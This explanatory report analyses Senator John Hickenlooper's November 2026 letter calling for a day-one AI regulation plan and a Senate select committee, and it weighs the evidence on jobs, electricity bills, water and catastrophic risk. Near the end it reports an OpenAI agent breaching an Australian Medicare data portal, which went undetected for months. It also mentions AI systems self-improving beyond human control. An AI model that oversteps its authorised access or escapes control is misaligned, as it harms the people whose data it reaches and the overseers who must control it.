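# Senator Hickenlooper's November 2026 letter on AI and the proposal for a Senate select committee

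## Who was the letter addressed to, and what was at stake in the Senate?

On 19 November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote a one-page letter about artificial intelligence to Senators Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Schumer and Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats, and the winner would become majority leader when a new Congress met in January 2027. Hickenlooper told them that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI, asked for a "day-one plan" to regulate it, and suggested that the Senate consider a select committee on the subject (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). The Democrats chose Schumer on 1 December.

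Senators often write to their leaders, usually with little effect, but Hickenlooper wrote while both men still needed votes and before he had said publicly which of them he would support.

### What a majority leader controls

The Constitution does not mention a majority leader. The post grew out of party practice, and its main power comes from the custom that the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first when several senators want to speak at once. This lets the leader move to take up one bill before anyone else can move to take up another, and so decide in practice what the full Senate debates and when. A bill can clear its committee with votes from both parties and then die because the leader never calls it up. The leader can also offer amendments first and fill all the available slots, so that nobody else's amendment gets a vote.

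A Senate leader whose party holds fewer than 60 seats can bring a bill to the floor and still fail to pass it, because ending debate on most business requires cloture, a vote that needs 60 of the 100 senators. The House of Representatives must also pass the bill. Then the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto.

Each party in the Senate elects its own leader, without a vote of the full chamber, and the larger party's leader becomes majority leader. Democrats choose theirs in a caucus that includes independents who sit with the party. Williams (2026), in *Chuck Schumer Wins Senate Democratic Leadership Election*, reported that current and incoming senators met privately at the Capitol this year and cast secret ballots, so newly elected senators could vote before taking their seats. In a caucus of 56, a candidate needs 29 votes to win.

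### Standing, select and joint committees

Much of the Senate's work on a bill happens in committee, before the leader can schedule the bill for the floor. A standing committee, such as Commerce or Finance, is permanent and can send bills to the full Senate. The Senate's rules fix its jurisdiction (the subjects on which it may receive bills, hold hearings and conduct oversight). A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject or inquiry, and the founding resolution determines the committee's powers. Some select committees could only investigate and report, but the Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976 and still in operation, also handles legislation. A joint committee has members from both the Senate and the House, and both chambers must agree to create it. These differences matter here because Hickenlooper raised the idea of a select committee and Van Hollen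 answered with a plan for a joint one.

### The midterm result

Before the elections of 3 November, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47. Democrats then won the House and took nine Senate seats from Republicans. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) lists the nine as Alaska, North Carolina, Maine, Ohio, Texas, Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi.

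Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats". The final count is 56 seats for the Democratic caucus and 44 for the Republicans. The caucus consists of 54 Democrats and two independents, Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Angus King of Maine.

His "could" was also reasonable on the day he wrote. Alaska was the last race to finish, and the Associated Press had called it for the Democrat, Mary Peltola, two nights earlier. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) gives Peltola 50.1 percent of first-choice votes and the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, 45.8 percent. The result was still unofficial, and the state aimed to certify it on 25 November. Before the election, the Justice Department had sued to block certification in case a second candidate named Dan Sullivan cost the senator his seat. A federal judge had dismissed the case,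 and the department had appealed. By the time the Associated Press called the race, Peltola had more votes than both Sullivans combined.

Hickenlooper added that Democrats had just won in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where they had not won Senate races "in decades". Democrats had last won a Senate election in Kansas in 1932, in Mississippi in 1982 and in Texas in 1988.

Fifty-six seats would give Democrats the committee chairs and control of the floor schedule from January. Whoever became leader could promise a plan for the first day and make AI the first thing the Senate debated. The leader could not promise a law, because ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes, which would require at least four Republicans, and the bill would then need President Donald Trump's signature.

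### Van Hollen's challenge to Schumer

Schumer could fairly claim some credit for the result. He had led the Senate's Democrats since 2017 (Sprunt, 2026, *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader*) and had been majority leader from 2021 to 2025. A leader whose party has just gained nine seats does not normally face a rival, but Van Hollen entered the race on 12 November, nine days after the election. In his opening statement, he argued that voters wanted a change from Trump's policies and also from "the status quo that isn't working for working people" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

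Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen competed in the first contested election for Senate Democratic leader in more than three decades, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Van Hollen ran as the candidate of the party's more progressive wing and admitted that winning would be difficult. Sanders, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan backed him, as did several newcomers, including Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, Troy Jackson of Maine and Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota.

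The caucus did not vote until December. *Colorado senators dodge Schumer question* (Frank and Scribner, 2026) reported on 17 November that Michael Bennet, Colorado's other senator, had helped push the date back. Bennet told Frank and Scribner that the delay would give the caucus time for a serious debate about its direction. It also gave undecided senators time to make requests of the candidates.

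Many senators were still undecided and could do the asking. In the same article, Frank and Scribner cited a count by the news site Axios of 13 public endorsements for Schumer and four for Van Hollen. Van Hollen told the cable channel MS NOW that he had "more than 10" senators on his side, most of whom had evidently not said so in public. On 23 November, Giella cited a tracker called The 29th Vote, which counted 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three against Schumer but without a candidate of their own, and about 31 unclear or undecided. Some of Schumer's apparent rise from 13 to 16 may be due to a difference in method between the two trackers.

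Schumer was well ahead in the later count, even though more than half the caucus was undeclared. He needed 13 more votes to reach 29, or about two in five of the 31 undeclared senators. Van Hollen needed 23 more. Even with the support of all three senators who opposed Schumer, Van Hollen would still have needed 20 of the 31, or nearly two in three. These figures are based on public statements, and senators are free to vote differently in a secret ballot.

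AI became one of the clearer differences between Van Hollen and Schumer. Van Hollen held a news conference on it on 19 November, the same day as Hickenlooper's letter. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reported that he called for mandatory safeguards on AI companies and for liability when their products cause harm. He also wanted to change congressional procedure so that bills opposed by powerful corporate interests could not languish indefinitely, a demand aimed at the powers of the office he was seeking. Hickenlooper was asking what the next leader would do about AI when Van Hollen was eager to discuss it and Schumer had reason not to leave the issue to him.

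### Hickenlooper's position

Colorado's voters had just reelected Hickenlooper to what he says is his last term. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported that he led the Republican Mark Baisley 61 percent to 35 on election night. Hickenlooper sits on the Commerce Committee, the standing committee whose jurisdiction includes science and technology policy, so AI was already part of his work and he didn't need a new committee to address it.

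Hickenlooper had not made his name as an opponent of the AI industry either. In February 2026 he and three colleagues, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to speed up AI research and develop standards for governing the technology. The press release, Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026), emphasises innovation and American leadership in its title.

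By November he was more worried, or at least more willing to say so. Speaking by video to a business conference on 16 November, three days before the letter, he said "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. In the same interview he said it was good that the AI companies were pushing as fast as they could, because he wanted American AI to be the best in the world. His models for regulation were nuclear weapons and aircraft, which the government controls closely but has not abolished. Gioino reported that he also called the midterm result not a mandate but "more of a to-do list, almost an audition", and he returned to the idea of an audition in the letter.

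On 17 November, Hickenlooper's spokesperson told Axios that he had not committed to either candidate. Bennet had not committed either. This gave the letter most of its leverage, since a senator who has already endorsed a candidate has little left to bargain with. An uncommitted senator can put the same question to both candidates, and each then has a reason to answer, if only because the other might answer first. Van Hollen replied in writing, and by 23 November he had posted his reply, which included an AI plan, for the rest of the caucus to read.

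Hickenlooper's influence on the race was limited, since he had one vote in 56. He did not promise it to whichever candidate gave the better answer, and because the ballot was secret, neither candidate could have checked whether he kept such a promise. It is also unclear whether the other undecided senators shared his priorities. When Bennet told Axios what the next leader should work on, he named affordability, health care and corruption in Washington, but not AI. Two people familiar with the result told ABC News that Schumer had won by 38 votes to 12, a margin too wide for one senator to have decided the race. But nobody outside the candidates' own teams could have known that margin on 19 November, when most of the caucus had yet to declare, and a candidate who ignored a question from an undecided colleague would have taken a risk for no obvious gain.

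### Timeline, September to December 2026

Two other Democratic senators proposed a select committee on AI before Hickenlooper did. They made their proposals before the election, when their party was still in the minority.

- September: Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Schumer and to John Thune, the Republican majority leader, asking for a bipartisan select committee from the start of the next Congress. The announcement is Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.
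- 29 September: Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported a similar call from Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico.
- 3 November: Democrats won control of the Senate and the House. Hickenlooper won re-election.
- 12 November: Van Hollen announced that he would run against Schumer for leader.
- 16 November: Hickenlooper questioned "unlimited" self-improvement by AI systems at a business conference.
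- 17 November: Axios reported that Hickenlooper and Bennet were uncommitted. That night the Associated Press called the Alaska race, which brought the Democratic caucus to 56.
- 19 November: Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen. Van Hollen held his news conference on AI.
- 20 November: News of the proposal spread nationally through the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), a report on how Senate Democrats were debating the quickest way to set up guardrails.
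- 23 November: *Newsweek* reported Van Hollen's written reply to Hickenlooper.
- 24 November: The Office of Senator John Hickenlooper put out a further statement, in which he warned of an AI "tipping point" and called on Congress to pass guardrails.
- 1 December: The Democratic caucus elected Schumer.

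## What does the letter say?

Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2026) published his letter in full. It has nine short paragraphs, the first half on why AI worries him and the second half on what to do about it. His wording softens as he goes. He states most of the dangers flatly, then says what the next leader "should" do, and later writes only that "we should consider" a select committee.

### What Hickenlooper asserts

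Hickenlooper opens by saying that AI "is threatening to upend every part of American life" and that the Senate is acting too slowly. He writes that the leadership race matters for these reasons. At least one of the two candidates, Van Hollen, already agreed with him about the Senate. Popli quoted Van Hollen as saying on the same day that the chamber "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI.

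Hickenlooper then thanks Schumer's leadership for the party's election gains but does not compliment Van Hollen. This is weak evidence of how he will vote, because Schumer had just led the party through a very good election and almost any Democrat would have thanked him. Hickenlooper writes that Democrats have a "two-year audition" before the presidential election to show that they can deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He does not define these priorities. "Accountability" could mean oversight of the Trump administration, but the only ones he later proposes to hold accountable are AI companies.

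He writes that after "two years of unchecked chaos" (presumably Trump's second term, though he does not name Trump), Americans want leadership from Washington, above all on AI. He says young people wonder how they will start a career, families fear higher energy bills, and farmers fear that data centres, the large computing sites that train and run AI models, will drain water supplies that are already short.

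Hickenlooper reports that families and farmers are worried, which would be true even if AI had no effect on bills or water. He goes further about young people, stating as fact that AI is "removing the first rung" of the career ladder. He was more careful in another letter, on labour statistics. To help understand long-term trends, he backed adding a new group of young people and questions about AI to the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows a sample of young Americans through their lives, according to his office.

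Hickenlooper's gravest warning, which he attributes to unnamed "AI experts," is that the short-term risk of a "catastrophic incident" grows as models become more capable. He does not tell Schumer and Van Hollen how large the risk is, what would count as a catastrophe, or how long the short term is.

Hickenlooper gives the benefits one sentence, writing that AI could help to solve "our greatest challenges" and bring breakthroughs in medicine and agriculture. He then returns to the dangers and adds extreme inequality, war, blackouts and terrorism. He first calls these "potential dangers", which come closer with every day the Senate fails to act. In the next sentence he omits "potential" and writes of "consequences that are both profound and irreversible". That phrase fits a loss of control over AI much better than a higher electricity bill, but he applies it to the whole list.

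### What he asks of the next leader

Hickenlooper mainly asks that the next majority leader have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation", meaning a plan rather than a law by the first day.

The plan "should include" three things:

- support for third-party evaluation, meaning testing of an AI model or its developer's practices by someone other than the developer
- measures against national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological risks
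- "clear rules of the road" to hold AI companies accountable

Hickenlooper attaches no bill, agency, penalty or deadline to any of them. He also does not mention the VET AI Act, his own bill on third-party evaluation. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, a site that collects senators' announcements, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for outside evaluators.

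He also writes that "we" need to examine how best to promote competition and open-source innovation. This request is weaker than the three above because he wants senators to study the question and doesn't propose an answer. It also applies to senators in general, not just the leader.

The plan does not closely match the worries that come before it. None of its items is specifically about jobs, energy bills or water, the concerns Hickenlooper attributes to ordinary Americans, although "rules of the road" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The letter expresses sympathy for young workers and farmers but offers them no specific remedy. Hickenlooper did have a policy for energy bills. Three days earlier, he had told *Fortune* that he backed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up approvals for energy projects and make data centres pay for the grid upgrades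 built to serve them. Gioino reported that the Senate had voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on the bill and that Trump had endorsed it. Perhaps Hickenlooper left it out because it was already advancing in the Senate.

Hickenlooper ends with his strongest wording, writing that the next leader "must be prepared to deliver" on the three priorities. He adds that he looks forward to hearing more about the candidates' plans, which Van Hollen took as an invitation to reply.

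### What he asks senators to consider

Hickenlooper uses the word "consider" for his two most ambitious ideas, the select committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement meant to keep AI systems from advancing on their own "beyond our ability to control them".

Hickenlooper introduces the committee by writing that the moment calls for more than legislation. He says it would have "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI, and that it could complement the work of the existing committees. That last point is probably meant to reassure the senators who run those committees, who would not welcome a rival. He wants the committee to keep a constant "spotlight" on AI. He does not say how many members it would have, how the parties would divide the seats, whether it could issue subpoenas or write bills, or when it would end.

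Hickenlooper asked for serious discussion of the committee, so a leader could hold one such discussion, decide against the committee, and still have done what he asked. Writing that he "urged" the Senate to create one therefore overstates the text. The Associated Press headline, in which a senator "proposes" a committee, is closer, since he did put the idea forward. Ruben Gallego had urged the Senate to create one in September, and his office used that verb when it announced his letter.

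Hickenlooper's office also led its 19 November announcement with his request for an agenda rather than with the committee. Targeted News Service, which republishes press releases, carried it under the headline "Hickenlooper Presses Senate Leadership Candidates to Outline AI Safety, Affordability and Accountability Agenda". The headline puts AI safety first, although the letter lists it last among its three priorities. The line beneath quotes his call for a day-one plan.

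Near the end, Hickenlooper writes that success will take a leadership team with the right agenda, and that this "starts with an open discussion within our caucus". "Open" seems to mean frank, since Democratic senators would be talking among themselves. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, wanted openness to the public, and argued that Schumer had made a "consequential mistake" three years earlier by conducting much of the Senate's AI work in private.

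### The reasoning, step by step

This section reconstructs an argument from Hickenlooper's letter, which does not lay one out formally. Each step below comes with the support he gives for it.

1. *AI threatens serious harm, and the danger grows as models improve.* He argues for this with examples and an appeal to experts, but cites no study, incident or figure.
2. *The Senate could reduce the danger but is acting too slowly.* He only states this. He names no stalled bill and gives no reason for the delay.
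3. *The majority leader has an "outsized role" in what the Senate does.* He states this too, although it needs little defence in a letter to two people competing for the job.
4. *Therefore the next leader should have a plan to regulate AI on the first day.*
5. *Legislation alone will not be enough.* His only hint of a reason is that the technology is "rapidly evolving".
6. *A select committee could help the Senate keep pace and keep attention on AI.* He describes these benefits but does not compare the committee with any alternative, such as more staff for the committees that already exist.
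7. *Therefore senators should consider creating one.*

The case for a plan is much stronger than the case for a committee. A plan takes little effort to make, and anyone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that the leader controls the Senate's agenda has good reason to want the leader to start with one.

Whether a committee would help depends on why the Senate is slow, which Hickenlooper does not explain. If senators lack time and expertise, a committee with its own staff could supply both. But if AI bills fail because leaders do not schedule them or because they cannot get 60 votes, a new committee would mostly add to the bills waiting for the floor. His modest conclusion still holds, because an idea can be worth considering before anyone has shown that it would work.

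He also assumes that a faster Senate would write good rules. Each day without action brings the dangers closer only if the action would reduce them. A badly designed law could leave the risks unchanged or slow the medical research he hopes for. One page leaves little room for such points, and Schumer and Van Hollen didn't need a policy paper to answer him. But the letter would do little to persuade a reader who wasn't already worried about AI.

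### Public risk and party advantage

Hickenlooper wants the Senate to protect people from AI. He also wants Democrats to get the credit, and hopes the committee will end up "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". He never mentions Republicans or uses the word "bipartisan".

Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This shows that the issue mattered to voters, but not that they trust Democrats to handle it. Hickenlooper's word "audition" suggests that he does not think the party has earned that trust yet.

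Democrats cannot do much of this alone. Senators can debate a resolution to create a committee, so opponents could force a cloture vote, which Democrats could not win without Republican votes. A Republican senator could reasonably point to Hickenlooper's sentence and ask why any Republican should vote for a committee meant to make Democrats look trustworthy.

Hickenlooper was writing to two Democrats about an internal party election, where an appeal to the party's interests is normal, but his office publicised the letter the day he sent it, so Republicans could read it too. Others chose their words with more care for Republican readers. Gallego had asked for a bipartisan committee, as had Ben Ray Luján, according to Keith. Van Hollen's reply was also more bipartisan than Hickenlooper's letter. Giella reported that Van Hollen promised to move bipartisan AI bills and set up a bipartisan joint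 committee.

The omission is odd given Hickenlooper's record. Two Republicans had joined his AI innovation bill in February, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, and he was supporting an energy bill that Trump had endorsed. Some Republicans were also interested in regulating AI. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expected Democrats to meet stiff opposition from the White House, which had a hands-off policy towards AI.

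How much the two purposes conflict depends on what Democrats hope to show voters by 2028. If they want a law to point to, they need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, and will have to share the credit. If they mainly want voters to see them taking AI more seriously than Republicans do, hearings might be enough. Hickenlooper's promise to "deliver" fits a law and his "spotlight" fits hearings, but he does not seem to notice that the two goals may call for different tactics.

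Hickenlooper kept making his case in public after sending the letter. On 24 November, *Hickenlooper Sounds the Alarm on AI Tipping Point* (Senator John Hickenlooper's office, 2026) announced a video and quoted him as saying that AI should "expand human potential, not make humans obsolete". On 3 December, two days after Schumer's victory, his office announced another video calling on Congress to pass guardrails immediately (Senator John Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Jensen Huang, of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, testified to the Senate Banking Committee the same day.

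### How the letter differs from his *Fortune* interview

Hickenlooper had discussed many of the same topics in his 16 November interview with Diane Brady of *Fortune*, where he sounded more enthusiastic about AI than in the letter.

In the interview, Hickenlooper said Democrats were auditioning and had to show they could lower costs and add jobs. In the letter three days later, he again described an audition, but he added AI safety to what Democrats had to show and mentioned jobs only among his worries.

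Hickenlooper told Brady that AI might not need "unlimited" recursive self-improvement, and described machines "reinventing themselves sometimes outside the fence line" of the domain they were supposed to stay in. Limits may satisfy someone who objects to unlimited self-improvement, but his letter goes further by raising the possibility of a ban. He was tentative both times.

Hickenlooper cited airplanes and nuclear weapons as examples of regulation, and the rules for both are stricter than anything in the letter. "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service," he said. A similar rule for AI would require a company to satisfy a regulator before it released a model. In the letter he asks for policies that support outside evaluation, but he does not say that a model must pass a test before release. The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter still, because no private company may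 own one. He probably meant only that the government already regulates dangerous technologies, but the comparisons give little guidance on how tightly it should regulate AI.

The largest difference is that the letter contains nothing about China or about staying ahead in AI. Hickenlooper told Brady that American frontier AI (the most capable models) had to lead because it had "the potential to dominate the globe", and that he was uncomfortable sharing American technology with China at any level. The omission matters most for the proposed ban, because a senator who wants the United States to lead would have to explain what happens if American companies stop building self-improving AI and Chinese companies continue.

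## Does the evidence support the letter's warnings about AI?

The evidence on Hickenlooper's warnings is uneven. Economists have studied young workers' jobs closely. Researchers also have decent national estimates of electricity and water use, although companies disclose little about individual sites. The evidence on catastrophe is mostly expert opinion, plus a series of incidents in 2026 that alarmed people but did little known damage.

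### Is AI removing entry-level jobs?

The best evidence for Hickenlooper's missing "first rung" comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a company that runs payroll for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees in a given month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could plausibly do. Software development and customer service rank high on this measure.

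Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed groups. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups. In data to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

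Firms did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Departures fell, and at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This fits Hickenlooper's image of a ladder fairly well, but it doesn't suggest mass layoffs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of them. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

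They also checked how people use AI in each occupation, using data that Anthropic publishes on Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in the same way where they mostly use it as an aid. High interest rates could explain a general hiring slump among the young, but it is hard to see why they would reduce employment mainly in the jobs that people automate.

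The evidence is weakest at separating the effect of AI from that of education, because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs and anything that hurts young graduates can look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and the margin of error included zero. But controlling for education may also remove some of AI's real effect, if AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. There is also a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

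The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT was released. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a plain-language summary, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause.

Other economists blame remote work. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimated that it explains 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Young and unemployed?*, they found that between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment rose by about one percentage point among young graduates in jobs that can be done remotely, while it fell slightly among older workers in the same fields. In jobs that must be done in person, little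 gap opened between young and old. The Harvard economist David Deming, who also prefers the remote-work explanation, told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

Remote work probably explains part of the problem, but it doesn't explain the later data well. Emanuel and her co-authors' comparison stops in 2024, and the gap in the payroll records kept widening until mid-2026. Adjusting for remote work alone reduces that gap only from 18 points to 15.

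Unemployment figures from summer 2026 point against Hickenlooper. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Summer is when new graduates look for work, and 2026 might have been the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among these graduates did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

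The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The rise therefore seems to have a broader cause than AI.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. *Fingerlakes1.com*, a local news site, reported the latest New York Fed figures in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026): 5.2 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, but 42.5 percent worked in jobs that typically do not require a degree. The New York Fed (2026) put the unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in March 2026 and 3.6 percent in March 2019. Underemployment is not new, so the 42.5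 percent figure does not prove that AI pushed any graduates into such jobs. It does show why the unemployment rate alone is a poor test of whether entry-level jobs for graduates are still available.

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

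Hickenlooper is therefore partly right. Employers are hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause. But "removing the first rung" treats AI as the established cause, while the researchers with the strongest evidence for that claim describe their finding as a correlation.

### Do data centres raise household electricity bills?

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. AI accounts for only some of this use, since data centres also run websites, video and ordinary business software.

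More demand doesn't necessarily raise bills. A utility has large fixed costs for power lines and substations. State regulators let it recover those costs from customers, with a profit, and commonly divide them according to how much each group of customers uses when demand peaks. A data centre adds to these costs but also pays a share of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility's grid costs $1 billion a year. Its 500,000 households make up half of peak demand, so they pay half of the cost, or $1,000 each. A data centre then adds 5 percent to peak demand, which lowers the households' share from 50 percent to 47.6 percent (50 divided by 105). Suppose also that the utility recovers a tenth of the price of any upgrade each year.

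| What happens | Yearly grid cost | Households' share | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1.00 billion | 50% | $1,000 |
| Data centre opens after a $100 million upgrade | $1.01 billion | 47.6% | $962 |
| Data centre opens after a $1 billion upgrade | $1.10 billion | 47.6% | $1,048 |
| Utility builds the $1 billion upgrade but the data centre never opens | $1.10 billion | 50% | $1,100 |

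Households break even if the upgrade costs $500 million. They save $38 a year with a cheap upgrade and pay $48 more with an expensive one, or $100 more if the data centre never arrives and the equipment isn't needed. This is why some regulators now make large customers sign long contracts with minimum payments.

Wiser and colleagues compared US states from 2019 to 2024 in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025) and found that growth in demand tended to reduce average electricity prices. The price of natural gas and spending on ageing grids, storms and wildfires did more to push prices up. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and its legislature's audit commission concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that they were paying their full share of costs at the time. But the commission expected the cost of new power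 plants and lines to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the organisation that runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The total rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $9.3 billion of the later figure to data centres. The auction also covers forecast demand, so households were paying more in 2025 partly because of data centres that companies had planned but not yet built.

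The energy bill that Hickenlooper supports would deal with only part of this. In the example above, making the data centre pay for its own upgrade would lower the household cost to $952, however expensive the upgrade was, if the data centre also paid its normal share of the existing grid. But a shortage of power plants could still raise the price of electricity for everyone.

Data centres have already raised bills in PJM's region. Evidence through 2024 does not show that they raised bills nationwide, but it predates much of the current building boom. Families have good reason to worry where supply is tight or where regulators let utilities build for customers who may never come.

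### Do data centres drain farmers' water?

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which then does not return to the local supply. They also use water indirectly, because many of the power plants that supply their electricity evaporate it too. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centres used about 17 billion gallons directly and about 211 billion indirectly in 2023. Much of the indirect use happens far from the data centres.

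Farms use far more water than data centres. The US Geological Survey's *Estimated Use of Water in the United States in 2015* (Dieter et al., 2018) estimated that irrigation consumed about 73 billion gallons a day. At that rate, American farms use as much water in about six hours as data centres used directly in all of 2023, and as much in about three days as data centres used directly and indirectly that year. Data centres have grown since then, but five times their direct use in 2023 would still equal little more than one day of irrigation.

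For a farmer whose river or aquifer is running low, local water use matters more than the national total. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water use. That would irrigate about 500 acres of crops at the national average rate, so a data centre can take a large share of a town's water while using no more than one good-sized farm. *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States* (Siddik et al., 2021) estimated that a fifth of data centres' direct water use came from areas with moderate to high water stress.

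In Colorado, Hickenlooper's state, farmers hold legal rights to set amounts of water, and older rights come first, so a data centre can't simply take theirs. It will more often buy water from a city. Farmers lose out when a growing city buys up farmland for its water rights. This has happened in Colorado for decades, mostly to supply homes, and a data centre adds to the city's demand. Where groundwater rules are weaker, a heavy user can also lower the water table under its neighbours' wells.

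Data center operators can cut their direct water use with cooling systems that recirculate water or rely on air, but these usually need more electricity. A town that is promised low water use may therefore face higher electricity demand.

The claim that data centres are draining farmers' water is far from true for the country as a whole, but it can be true of a particular dry valley. Identifying those valleys requires site-by-site figures that many companies do not publish.

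### Is a catastrophic incident becoming more likely?

Hickenlooper says experts are warning of this, and some prominent ones are. Gioino reported that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper in September 2026 warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". Alan Chan, one of its lead authors, said valid safety mechanisms were not in place. These warnings describe a process that could get out of hand, but they don't include an estimate of how likely a disaster is in the next year or two.

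Surveys offer estimates of the risk, but usually over a much longer period. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question set no deadline, so the answers are weak evidence about the short term.

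A study of biological risk comes much closer to what Hickenlooper wrote. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to manage this before 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. With stricter safeguards on AI models and on companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

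This supports Hickenlooper, because the experts expected the danger to grow with the models' abilities and had underestimated how soon those abilities would arrive. But the figures, including the fivefold increase, are still judgements about something that has never happened.

The incidents of 2026 are more concrete evidence. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", November 2026).

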